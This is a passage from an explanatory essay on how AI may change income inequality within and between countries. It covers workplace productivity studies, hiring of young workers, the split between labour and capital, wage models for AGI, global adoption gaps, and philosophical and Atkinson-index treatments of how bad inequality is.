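Income from work may become more equal even as owners gain. Some of the best evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes the AI assistant their company gave them. It was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested what to ask customers and how to explain the answers. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced solved about 30% more. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience performed about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

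All these people did the same job for the same company, which had chosen them for it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) compared people with very different schooling. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in a business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. They earned up to about $18, depending on how well they did.

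Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) With AI, both groups scored much higher, and the gap shrank to 0.139, about a quarter of its former size. The more educated participants still used the tool somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed requests.

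The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the same business problem. Less educated people who had used AI scored slightly higher, by 0.171 standard deviations, than those who had not, so they had not just copied answers they didn't understand. But they again scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated users. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant and put in little effort scored well on the main task but not on these later questions.

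Cruces and colleagues also review studies with conflicting results on whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. But among more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to those with experience. In Kenya, an AI business adviser helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt weaker ones. One possible reason for the difference is that an AI assistant for support agents gives advice about a narrow, familiar problem, while an entrepreneur has to judge which advice to follow.

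These studies measure performance, and higher performance doesn't automatically bring higher pay. If AI lets more people do a skilled job, the newcomers may earn more than before while competition lowers the pay of those already doing it. Althoff and Reichardt try to estimate the result for the whole American labour market. In their model, AI can automate tasks, speed them up, or simplify them to require less skill. In the middle of three scenarios for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and pay at the 90th percentile falls by 24% relative to pay at the 10th. Most of this narrowing of the pay gap comes from simplification, which opens better jobs to people who previously lacked the skills for them.

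That estimate assumes that everyone adopts AI. But *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports from census data that 77% of American adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of adoption, which are highest for less skilled workers, the pay ratio still falls by 15%, but the gain in average wages shrinks to 0.3%. Their model's prediction that pay gaps will narrow is therefore more robust than its prediction that average wages will rise.

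RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* also predicts slightly larger gains for people on lower incomes. In its model, real wages rise in every occupation, and people who did not finish high school gain most, about 9.3%. But this result depends on workers moving out of shrinking occupations. If they can't move easily, the gains are more unequal.

### Fewer openings for beginners

AI assistants can only help beginners who have jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

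Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of job losses across the economy. The declines came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. They were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to assist with their work. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, finds that jobs in which AI assists people also tend to pay more than those in which it automates their tasks.

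Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release, it shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies.

Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, points to research suggesting that working from home is the cause instead, because beginners who work remotely are harder to train and supervise. The gap in the ADP data persists after Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Leigh cites a study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations, but that the firms that adopted chatbots did not account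 for the fall. He also cites an Australian government report, which found that entry-level employment had mostly held up.

The Danish research also found no significant effect of chatbots on workers' pay or hours. The economists Makridis and Johnston, writing in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, object that it compares users and non-users in the same occupation, so it could miss a change that affects an entire industry or region. Collective agreements also cover about 82% of Danish workers, compared with about 12% of Americans, and pay set by these agreements adjusts slowly. These are good reasons not to apply the wage finding to the United States, but they don't explain why the hiring slowdown in Denmark had so little to do with which firms used AI. That weak connection remains the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American hiring slowdown.

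AI may instead be slowing pay rises. Lichtenberg describes a study by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, that matched records of how people use the chatbot Claude with wages in 321 occupations. Only 11 of these counted as highly exposed to AI. After 2023, real wages in those 11 grew 6.7 percentage points less than in occupations with low exposure. The shortfall was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect on the best-paid quarter. Apollo estimates that 5.8 million workers are missing out on about $28 billion a year.

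Apollo found slower pay growth and no significant change in employment, while the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found lower employment among the young and little change in base pay. The employment results could both be right, because Apollo's figure covers all ages and could show no significant change even if employment fell among the youngest. The disagreement about pay is harder to explain. Apollo's exposed group contains only 11 occupations, so an unrelated setback in two or three of them could account for much of its result.

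The evidence on beginners is still compatible with the experiments. AI could make new support agents much more productive and also let the company hire fewer of them. The pay gap among those with jobs would then shrink, but the comparison would leave out the people who were never hired.

### Profits, share prices and cities

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that American workers' share of income has fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947, while profit margins are at a record high. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told her that the productivity gains behind these numbers largely predate the AI boom and come from a decade of ordinary automation, investment and cautious hiring. Lichtenberg describes Morgan Stanley's analysis of the second quarter of 2026, which attributes the latest rise in profits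 to companies charging more while their costs hardly changed.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to speed up the decline even without replacing anyone. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, which hold a lot of expensive equipment but employ very few people. If that money would otherwise have built houses and factories, the shift reduces demand for workers. Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts that this will cause mass unemployment but thinks it will slow wage growth and might even reduce real wages.

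Makridis and Johnston try to measure this split directly, using records that cover more than 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compare industries within each state whose pre-pandemic mix of occupations made them more or less exposed to AI. By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had about 10% more output, 3.9% more jobs and a 4.8% larger total wage bill. Wages make up about 60% of output, so the increase in wages equals about 2.9% of output (0.6 × 4.8%), out of a total gain of 10%. Workers therefore received about 29 cents of each additional dollar of output, and owners received the other 71.

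Makridis and Johnston write that this lowers the labour share by five percentage points, but their figures imply a smaller fall, from 60% to about 57%. The gains also began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston credit earlier AI tools for programmers and writers, but few companies used those tools at the time. The pandemic is another possible explanation, because industries with many programmers and office workers adapted to it more easily. The study is better evidence that recent growth in these industries has favoured owners than that AI is the reason.

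The effect on wealth is more visible. Lichtenberg cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, half of it from shares. The bank expects AI-related companies to provide nearly 40% of earnings growth at America's largest listed companies this year and next. The gains from shares went mostly to people who already owned them, although a fall in the stock market could reverse those gains.

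High salaries at AI companies leave some people who live nearby worse off. In San Francisco, they have helped push up rents and house prices, which reduces what everyone else's pay can buy. CNN's *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind* (2026) describes a food pantry in the city with more than 200 people on its waiting list, a couple of miles from a cluster of major AI companies. Cities may also have more to lose if AI replaces office work. Lichtenberg cites research by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in which 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI were mainly urban.

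### How both patterns can hold at once

Pay can become more equal while total income becomes less equal, because total income also includes income from capital. Suppose that the capital share in the imaginary country rises from 40% to 60%, and that AI also narrows pay gaps so much that the top tenth earn 20% of wages instead of 30%. If they still receive 70% of capital income, their share of all income is now 0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 50%, up from 46%. Their share of wages would have to fall to 10% to bring this back to 46%, and they would then earn no more from work, on average, than everyone else.

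A small shift towards capital is much easier to offset. If the capital share rose by three percentage points, roughly what Makridis and Johnston's figures imply for a more exposed industry, the top tenth's share of wages would only have to fall from 30% to 28% to offset it. The narrowing of wages that Althoff and Reichardt predict could plausibly achieve that. AI could therefore reduce inequality overall at today's levels of automation. The argument that it will greatly increase inequality depends on a much bigger shift towards capital than anyone has yet measured.

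The same household can also earn both wages and investment income. Lichtenberg reports that median pay in the American occupations most exposed to AI is $97,000, compared with $46,000 in the least exposed. If AI replaced some of these well-paid workers or held down their salaries, wage inequality would fall. But many of them own shares, so they could recover part of the loss as investors, while a low-paid call-centre worker could not. At the International Monetary Fund, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, using a task model and household data. They argue that predictions of rising inequality and predictions of falling inequality describe different channels through which AI affects the economy.

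Evidence from experiments within one occupation can also mislead about inequality across the whole economy, as GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* explains. An AI assistant might narrow the gap between junior and senior lawyers while raising all lawyers' pay relative to that of cleaners, whose work it hardly affects.

The capital share also includes more than AI companies' profits. Leigh notes that factories used to buy their own machines, whereas many businesses now rent AI from a few suppliers, which could charge every other industry for access. Barr considers this possible because the leading companies have more data and computing power and can use their AI to develop the next version. But he also describes a future in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity, so its suppliers earn little and much of the gain reaches ordinary people as lower prices.

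### If AI could do nearly all work

The studies above cover AI systems that mostly work alongside people. In July 2026, economists and technologists published a joint statement warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), almost 2,000 people have signed it, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. The signatories think AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, with large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards both possible.

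Forecasts of what this would do to incomes vary enormously. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think the forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists leave it out of their models. Some economists now include AGI in their models.

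*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models how automation affects wages. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that computers master harder and harder ones. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. But the growing stock of machines also produces more of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which of these happens faster.

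Suppose a product takes ten steps, all of them necessary. If machines do nine of them almost for free, the person who does the tenth is the only scarce input, and most of the product's value can go to that person as pay. Wages could be higher than ever at this point. Once a machine can do the tenth step too, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising forever if there is an endless supply of tasks too complex for machines. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can also fall earlier if automation spreads faster than companies can build the machines it requires and too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising, because in the model they also rise shortly before some of the worst outcomes.

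Restrepo reaches a less drastic result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still have jobs, because computing power is limited and has other uses. Their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing power that could earn $80 elsewhere, their wage will be about $80 an hour. That could be more than they earn today. But a more efficient program that needed a tenth of the computing power would reduce their wage to about $8 an hour, unless computing power became more valuable.

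Even in the version with high wages, the economy keeps growing with the supply of computing power while the value of human work levels off, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. In the imaginary country, the top tenth's share of income would then approach 70%, their share of the capital. Someone without capital could be better off than today and still receive almost none of the new income, unless the government taxed the owners and distributed the revenue.

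## How AI could widen gaps between countries

A national government can tax the owners of AI and share the revenue among its citizens. No authority can do this for the whole world, and foreign aid is small compared with national budgets. AI could therefore leave poor countries far behind even if every rich country divided its own gains fairly. The claim that AI-driven inequality threatens humanity as a whole, and not just particular societies, depends partly on inequality between countries.

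### The share of inequality that lies between countries

Economists often measure global inequality with the *Theil index*. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it splits exactly into a part between countries and a part within them. If *x* is a person's income and *m* is the world average, the index is the average, over everyone in the world, of

(*x*/*m*) × ln(*x*/*m*).

The index is 0 when everyone has the same income. Economists find the between-country part by replacing each person's income with their country's average and recalculating the index.

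Suppose the world consists of four people. Two live in a rich country and earn 60 and 20, and two live in a poor country and earn 15 and 5. The Theil index of inequality is 0.324. If each person earned their country's average instead, 40 or 10, the index would be 0.193, so about 60% of the inequality is between the countries. If AI then raises every income by 10% in the rich country and 2% in the poor one, everyone is better off and inequality within each country is unchanged, but the global index rises by about 5%.

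The *World Inequality Report 2022*, by Lucas Chancel, Thomas Piketty and colleagues, applied this method to two centuries of income data. Differences between countries made up 11% of global inequality in 1820, 57% in 1980 and 32% in 2020. The share fell after 1980 because China, India and some other poor countries grew quickly while incomes within many countries became more unequal.

*Poverty and Shared Prosperity 2016*, a World Bank study based on household surveys and a related index, put the between-country share of global inequality higher, at about two-thirds in 2013. Surveys miss much of the income of the very rich, which makes inequality within countries look smaller than it is. The *World Inequality Report* corrects for this with tax records and national accounts, so its estimate of about a third is probably the better guide to income before tax. Even if the share is only a third,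 AI could still change global inequality a great deal without changing the distribution inside any one country.

### Who owns the computing power and the models

The best recent figures on ownership come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to assess evidence about AI for governments. Its preliminary July 2026 report compares countries by their share of the 500 largest known AI chip clusters and by the number of notable AI models their institutions produced in 2025.

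| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, has roughly 140 times as much of this computing power per person as the countries outside the United States and China. But those countries include Japan and all of Europe, so most rich countries also depend on computers elsewhere. A company in Nairobi can rent American computing power over the internet, as a company in Madrid does. The location of the machines is a better guide to who earns the profits and who could cut off the supply than to who uses AI.

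Few newcomers can afford to compete. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the biggest American AI companies are expected to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure this year, which is more than Argentina's annual output. Several steps in making advanced chips also each depend on a single company with at least 80% of the world market, such as ASML for the machines that print the circuits and Nvidia for the designs.

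Some of this money reaches poorer countries. Developing countries supply about half of global exports of the products used to build AI systems, led by China, then Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. None of these five is a low-income country. Kenyans have also found work labelling the data that developers use to train models. In 2023, some earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when Kenya's minimum wage was about $1.20.

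### Who can use AI

New technologies used to reach poor countries slowly. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to spread from high-income to lower-income countries, electricity about 40, and computers and the internet about 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic.

However, a technology that reaches a country quickly may not be used heavily there. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation of a UN Development Programme (UNDP) report with the same title, draws on research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri into how technologies spread over two centuries. They distinguished how long a technology took to reach a country from how intensively people used it afterwards. The delays shrank but the gaps in use grew, and they attribute most of the divergence in incomes since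 1820 to these two changes.

This pattern may be repeating with AI. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap across whole populations is wider, because these percentages exclude people who are not online. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts their number at 2.2 billion.

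The web page for UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* says that nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries. That is about 840 million people, or only about one in eight of the 6.8 billion who live in low- and middle-income countries. In some rich countries two in three people use AI, while in many low-income countries close to 5% do.

The gap looks much smaller among businesses. The World Bank surveyed companies in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand in 2026. On average, about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 employees had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of similar companies in the United States. But the survey covered only registered companies with at least five workers and left out farming, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. A yes-or-no question about chatbots also can't distinguish a shopkeeper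 who occasionally asks for a slogan from a company that has rebuilt its accounting around AI.

Some of the obstacles to using AI are older than the technology. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no dependable internet connection. Of the region's ten-year-olds, 89% could not read and understand a simple text. A chatbot that speaks can help people who cannot read, but they still need power, a phone signal and a chatbot that works in a language they understand. Developers build and test AI in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

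Imported systems can also fail when local conditions differ from those in their training data. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 performed much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. In Nigeria, an AI adviser trained on foreign data recommended too many laboratory tests. Such advice can waste a larger share of a poor clinic's budget than of a rich one's.

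### Call centres

Countries such as India and the Philippines have created many office jobs answering calls and processing paperwork for foreign companies. The work brings in money from abroad, but it consists largely of reading, writing and talking, which language models do well. If AI is already closing off this route to development, the effect should appear early in call centres.

Employment figures for one country would not show whether call-centre jobs were disappearing worldwide. For example, if the Philippines gained 50,000 call-centre jobs while other countries lost 550,000, the world would have 500,000 fewer. A country's total outsourcing employment could also rise while its number of telephone agents fell, because the industry includes data processing and back-office work.

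Growth in the Philippines might not last, either. Companies in rich countries might close their own call centres and move the remaining calls to cheaper places, in which case the Philippines would gain a larger share of a shrinking business. Or they might replace their own agents with chatbots first and their foreign suppliers later. Either way, Philippine employment could hold up for the first few years, so early figures would not show which was happening.

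Most of the customer-support agents in the experiment described earlier worked in the Philippines. With an AI assistant, the agents solved 15% more problems per hour, so their employer could handle the same number with about 13% fewer hours of work. The number of jobs grows only if better and cheaper service increases demand by more than 15%.

The evidence so far on exported services is mixed. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. It also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. In India, employers advertised fewer of the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily take over, and the drop was largest for beginners.

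Losing a job may hurt more in countries with little unemployment insurance or money for retraining. Schellekens names Vietnam and the Philippines as countries where AI could displace workers in vulnerable industries and the government lacks the money to support them. But the evidence for a fall in freelance work comes from a single platform, and the studies of outsourcing disagree, so it is not yet clear whether the main exporting countries are losing this work overall.

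### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country can have many AI users but little control over the systems they use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that most countries rely on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". A supplier could raise its prices or withdraw, and a government might lack both the access and the staff to check a foreign model for bias.

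The panel points out that many countries rely on taxing labour. When a foreign company's software replaces local workers, their government loses the tax on their wages, while most of the new profit may be taxable elsewhere. The government then has less revenue to compensate the people who lost their jobs. A shift of income from labour to capital is therefore harder to correct in a country where foreigners own the capital.

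Building everything at home would not solve this for most countries. A national data centre still needs imported chips and may push up local electricity prices. The World Bank recommends open models and shared regional computing instead of full independence.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the numerical values that the model learned in training, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take it back, and sensitive data can stay in the country. This protects countries against being cut off, but the protection may not last. The proportion of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer has almost no way to stop them, so developers and governments may become less willing to publish open models as the models become more dangerous.

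### Forecasts of who gains most

In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund try to combine several of these channels in a model of the world economy. Groups of countries in the model differ in how much of their work AI could affect, how well prepared they are to use AI, and how easily they can obtain the necessary data and technology. Industries also benefit to different degrees. The economists find that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrow the gap in the model but are unlikely to close it.

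These results rest on assumptions about AI's effect on productivity, not measurements of it. But a wider gap is hard to avoid when countries start from such different incomes. A 5% gain on an average income of $50,000 is $2,500, while a 2.5% gain on $1,000 is $25.

The World Bank also expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing countries if jobs and adoption follow current trends. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption in advanced economies, and developing countries could catch up on adoption. If the gains were 2% and 1%, for example, using AI as widely as advanced economies do would raise developing countries' gain to about 1.7%.

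Its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s suggests that AI could greatly slow, but not stop, convergence, the process by which poorer countries catch up with richer ones. In this scenario, AI raises annual potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Over ten years, developing countries' total output would grow by about 13% relative to that of advanced economies, compared with about 33% without AI. Output per person would catch up even more slowly, because developing countries' populations are growing faster. The average for developing countries also combines China and India with much poorer countries that may not be catching up at all.

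UNDP's economists are more pessimistic. "We think that AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries," Philip Schellekens told journalists, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). His presentation describes a "capability gap", in which rich countries are better able to turn AI into growth, health and good government, and a "vulnerability gap", in which poor countries have fewer means of coping with lost jobs or faulty systems. He expects the forces that widen inequality between countries to outweigh those that narrow it.

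Schellekens supports this mainly with evidence about present conditions. In Asia and the Pacific, average income in the richest country is about 200 times that in the poorest, and only one in four city dwellers can use basic spreadsheet functions. He also uses the IMF's index of how prepared countries are for AI, so the UNDP and IMF conclusions partly rest on the same data. The evidence convincingly shows that countries start from unequal positions. But China and India also started far behind before their recent growth, so unequal starting points alone do not show that the gap will widen.

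### The case for convergence

AI could help poor countries most by supplying expertise they lack. Training enough doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers takes decades, while a working AI adviser can reach millions of people soon after its release. A country with one radiologist for every million people has more to gain from software that reads scans than a country with a hundred.

The World Bank emphasises "small AI", meaning cheap tools that do narrow tasks and work with basic phones or poor connections. In Ghana, an AI maths tutor called Rori teaches children by text message. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of extra learning, for about $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to invest up to a third more and saved others as much as $560. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of images let clinics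 screen nearly 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease.

Successful pilots are a weak basis for predicting national growth, though. Screening more patients prevents blindness only if they can get treatment afterwards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that a similar programme in India, which has screened more than 600,000 people, worked because a network of clinics was already there to treat them. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The World Bank, which has its own programme to promote small AI, acknowledges that solid evidence of faster growth or better public services on a large scale is hard to find.

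The World Bank also estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It estimates that AI could assist with 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, and *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) puts that share at just over 18% in advanced economies. Developing countries therefore have between three and four jobs that AI could assist for every one it could automate, while rich countries have slightly more than one.

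That ratio is the strongest statistical argument for convergence, but it describes what AI could do in principle. A farmer without a phone signal is safe from automation but also can't get advice from AI. Low exposure can also mean low gains, because AI helps most with office work, which poor countries have the least of. If robots become cheap and capable enough to do manual work, poor countries could lose both their protection from automation and the advantage that low wages give them in manufacturing.

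Workers will not necessarily receive the gains from jobs that AI assists. Lena Simet argues in *AI Has a Labor Problem* (2026) that the experience of gig workers, whose tasks and pay algorithms often set, gives reason to doubt the World Bank's confidence unless governments regulate more strictly. If she is right, AI's effect on ordinary incomes in poor countries depends on labour law as well as on access to electricity and phones.

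Despite its optimistic title, the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) warns, as the Bank's critics do, that AI could widen gaps between countries "without deliberate action". The Bank and its critics differ mainly over how likely governments are to take that action in time. Middle-income countries with good phone networks, many skilled programmers and some manufacturing have a realistic chance of catching up faster. The outlook is much worse for the poorest countries. By June 2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

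## Whether inequality on this scale is itself a catastrophe-sized harm

AI could raise incomes slightly in the poorest countries and still leave those countries far behind. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with that outcome if nobody is poorer than before. Their reasons determine which harms a researcher should count when classifying the risk.

### Whether a gap is bad when nobody loses

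Suppose half the world's people have a well-being level of 10 and the other half have 20. AI then raises the first group to 11 and the second to 40. These are units of well-being, not money, so going from 10 to 11 is as large a benefit as going from 39 to 40.

Some *egalitarians* believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) calls this the telic view. A telic egalitarian would say that AI has made this imaginary world worse in one way, because the gap has grown from 10 to 29, and better in another, because everyone has gained. Most telic egalitarians care about both equality and how well off people are, and have no formula for weighing them. Parfit expects most of them to prefer a world with everyone at 150 to one with half at 101 and half at 200, although the second has a slightly higher total. If the lower half were at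 130 instead of 101, they might not know which world to prefer.

Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made the *levelling-down objection* to this view famous. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be good in one way, however it happens. A disaster that dragged the people at 40 down to 11 and helped nobody would be good in that one respect, and so would blinding everyone who can see. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian whom Parfit quotes, accepts this implication. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but he would not blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." Parfit (2012) replies that a theory can reach sensible overall verdicts and still be implausible because of the reasons it gives for them.

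Stopping AI in the imaginary world would return the gap from 29 to 10 but make everyone worse off, so someone who wanted to stop it would need a reason beyond reducing inequality.

Other egalitarians object to inequality only when it comes from unfair treatment, which Parfit calls the deontic view. They can ignore the levelling-down objection, since they do not think a gap is bad in itself. Whether they object to inequality from AI depends on how it arises. On one version of the view, people who produce something together have a claim to equal shares of it. A supporter could argue that millions of people helped to produce AI wealth, because AI models learn from their writing and recorded work. But such views often cover only the members of one community, and Parfit points out that the greatest inequalities are global. A farmer in a country that contributed nothing to AI might have no claim.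 Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, rejected judging a distribution by its pattern. If the owners of AI acquired it legitimately, he would see no injustice in a gap of any size.

### Having enough, and standing as an equal

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Few people deny that it is bad when some have too little, but his claim that gaps do not matter once everyone has enough is controversial. On his view, whether the imaginary world has a problem depends on whether 11 is enough. If it is, AI may have solved the problem of people having too little, and the richer half could rise to 4,000 without creating a new one. If it isn't, half of humanity still has too little, as it did before AI, though it is slightly better off.

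Parfit's alternative is the *priority view*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and it would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a destitute person's claim to help does not depend on anyone else being rich. On this view the change from 10 and 20 to 11 and 40 is an improvement, and the wider gap is not in itself regrettable. There may still be a great deal to regret if the same technology could have produced 20 and 30, because the poorer half then missed a further gain of nine units. Parfit writes that what is bad is that such people are "worse off than they might have been".

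Anderson (1999) argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* that philosophers went wrong by concentrating on who has how much. She argues that movements for equality, such as those against slavery, caste and the exclusion of disabled people, aim to end oppression and let people live together as equals. Once everyone has the means to take part in society as an equal, she writes, further income gaps "do not seem so troubling in themselves". She thinks the acceptable size of the gap depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into social status or influence over elections.

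Philosophers now call this family of views relational egalitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), some of its supporters are chiefly concerned with power that lacks accountability or democratic control. For them, the people at 40 are a danger if they own the systems that the people at 11 use to find work, borrow money and learn the news. The same gap could be tolerable if strong barriers separated wealth from politics.

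So only telic egalitarians object to the wider gap regardless of its effects, and even they might judge the change an improvement overall. If AI pushed the poorer half from 10 down to 5, nearly all these philosophers would have grounds to object. The argument that AI-driven inequality is a catastrophe in itself is therefore much stronger when based on absolute losses or domination than on the size of the gap.

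### Putting a price on inequality

An extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call *diminishing marginal utility*. *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2023) cites survey evidence that doubling a household's income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points in life satisfaction, whether the household starts rich or poor. On this evidence, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so raising one person's income from $10,000 to $20,000 would do as much good as raising another's from $80,000 to $160,000, for an eighth of the money.

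This makes it possible to express the cost of inequality as an amount of money. Suppose one person earns $10,000 and another $40,000, an average of $25,000. With logarithmic utility, their average well-being is the same as if both earned $20,000. The inequality therefore costs them as much as if each had earned $25,000 and lost $5,000, or 20%, of it. This percentage is the *Atkinson index*, named after the British economist Anthony Atkinson.

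Applying the index to the whole world requires an assumption about how incomes are spread. A common one is that they are *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve. Most people then earn less than the average, and a long tail of people earn far more. A single number, σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms, describes the spread. The Gini coefficient is

G = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1,

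where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The loss of welfare, as a share of average income, is

1 − exp(−σ²/2).

Now suppose that the global Gini coefficient is 0.60 and AI raises it to 0.70.

1. At 0.60, Φ(σ/√2) must be 0.80. This makes σ about 1.19 and the loss about 51%.
2. At 0.70, Φ(σ/√2) must be 0.85. This makes σ about 1.47 and the loss about 66%.

At the start, people are as well off on average as if 49% of the world's income were shared equally among them. Afterwards, the figure is 34%. Average income would have to grow by about 44% (0.493/0.342 ≈ 1.44) to make up for the change, which would take about 18 years at 2% a year. In a lognormal distribution, the median is also exp(−σ²/2) times the average, so the same 44% growth is needed to keep the median income from falling.

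The change in median income understates the losses of poorer people. With no growth, median income falls by 31%, a person at the 10th percentile loses about half their income, and only about the richest 9% gain. With 44% growth, everyone in the poorer half still loses, and the person at the 10th percentile is about 30% poorer. Average income has to slightly more than double before that person recovers their original income. If inequality rose this much, AI would have to produce enormous growth to make nearly everyone richer.

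The result also depends on how much extra weight a dollar gets when it goes to someone poorer. The Atkinson index sets this weight with a parameter, ε. For lognormal incomes, the loss is 1 − exp(−εσ²/2). Logarithmic utility corresponds to ε = 1.

| ε | Value of a dollar to someone with half the income | Loss at a Gini of 0.60 | Loss at a Gini of 0.70 | Growth needed to offset the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
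| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 30% | 42% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 51% | 66% | 44% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 76% | 88% | 108% |

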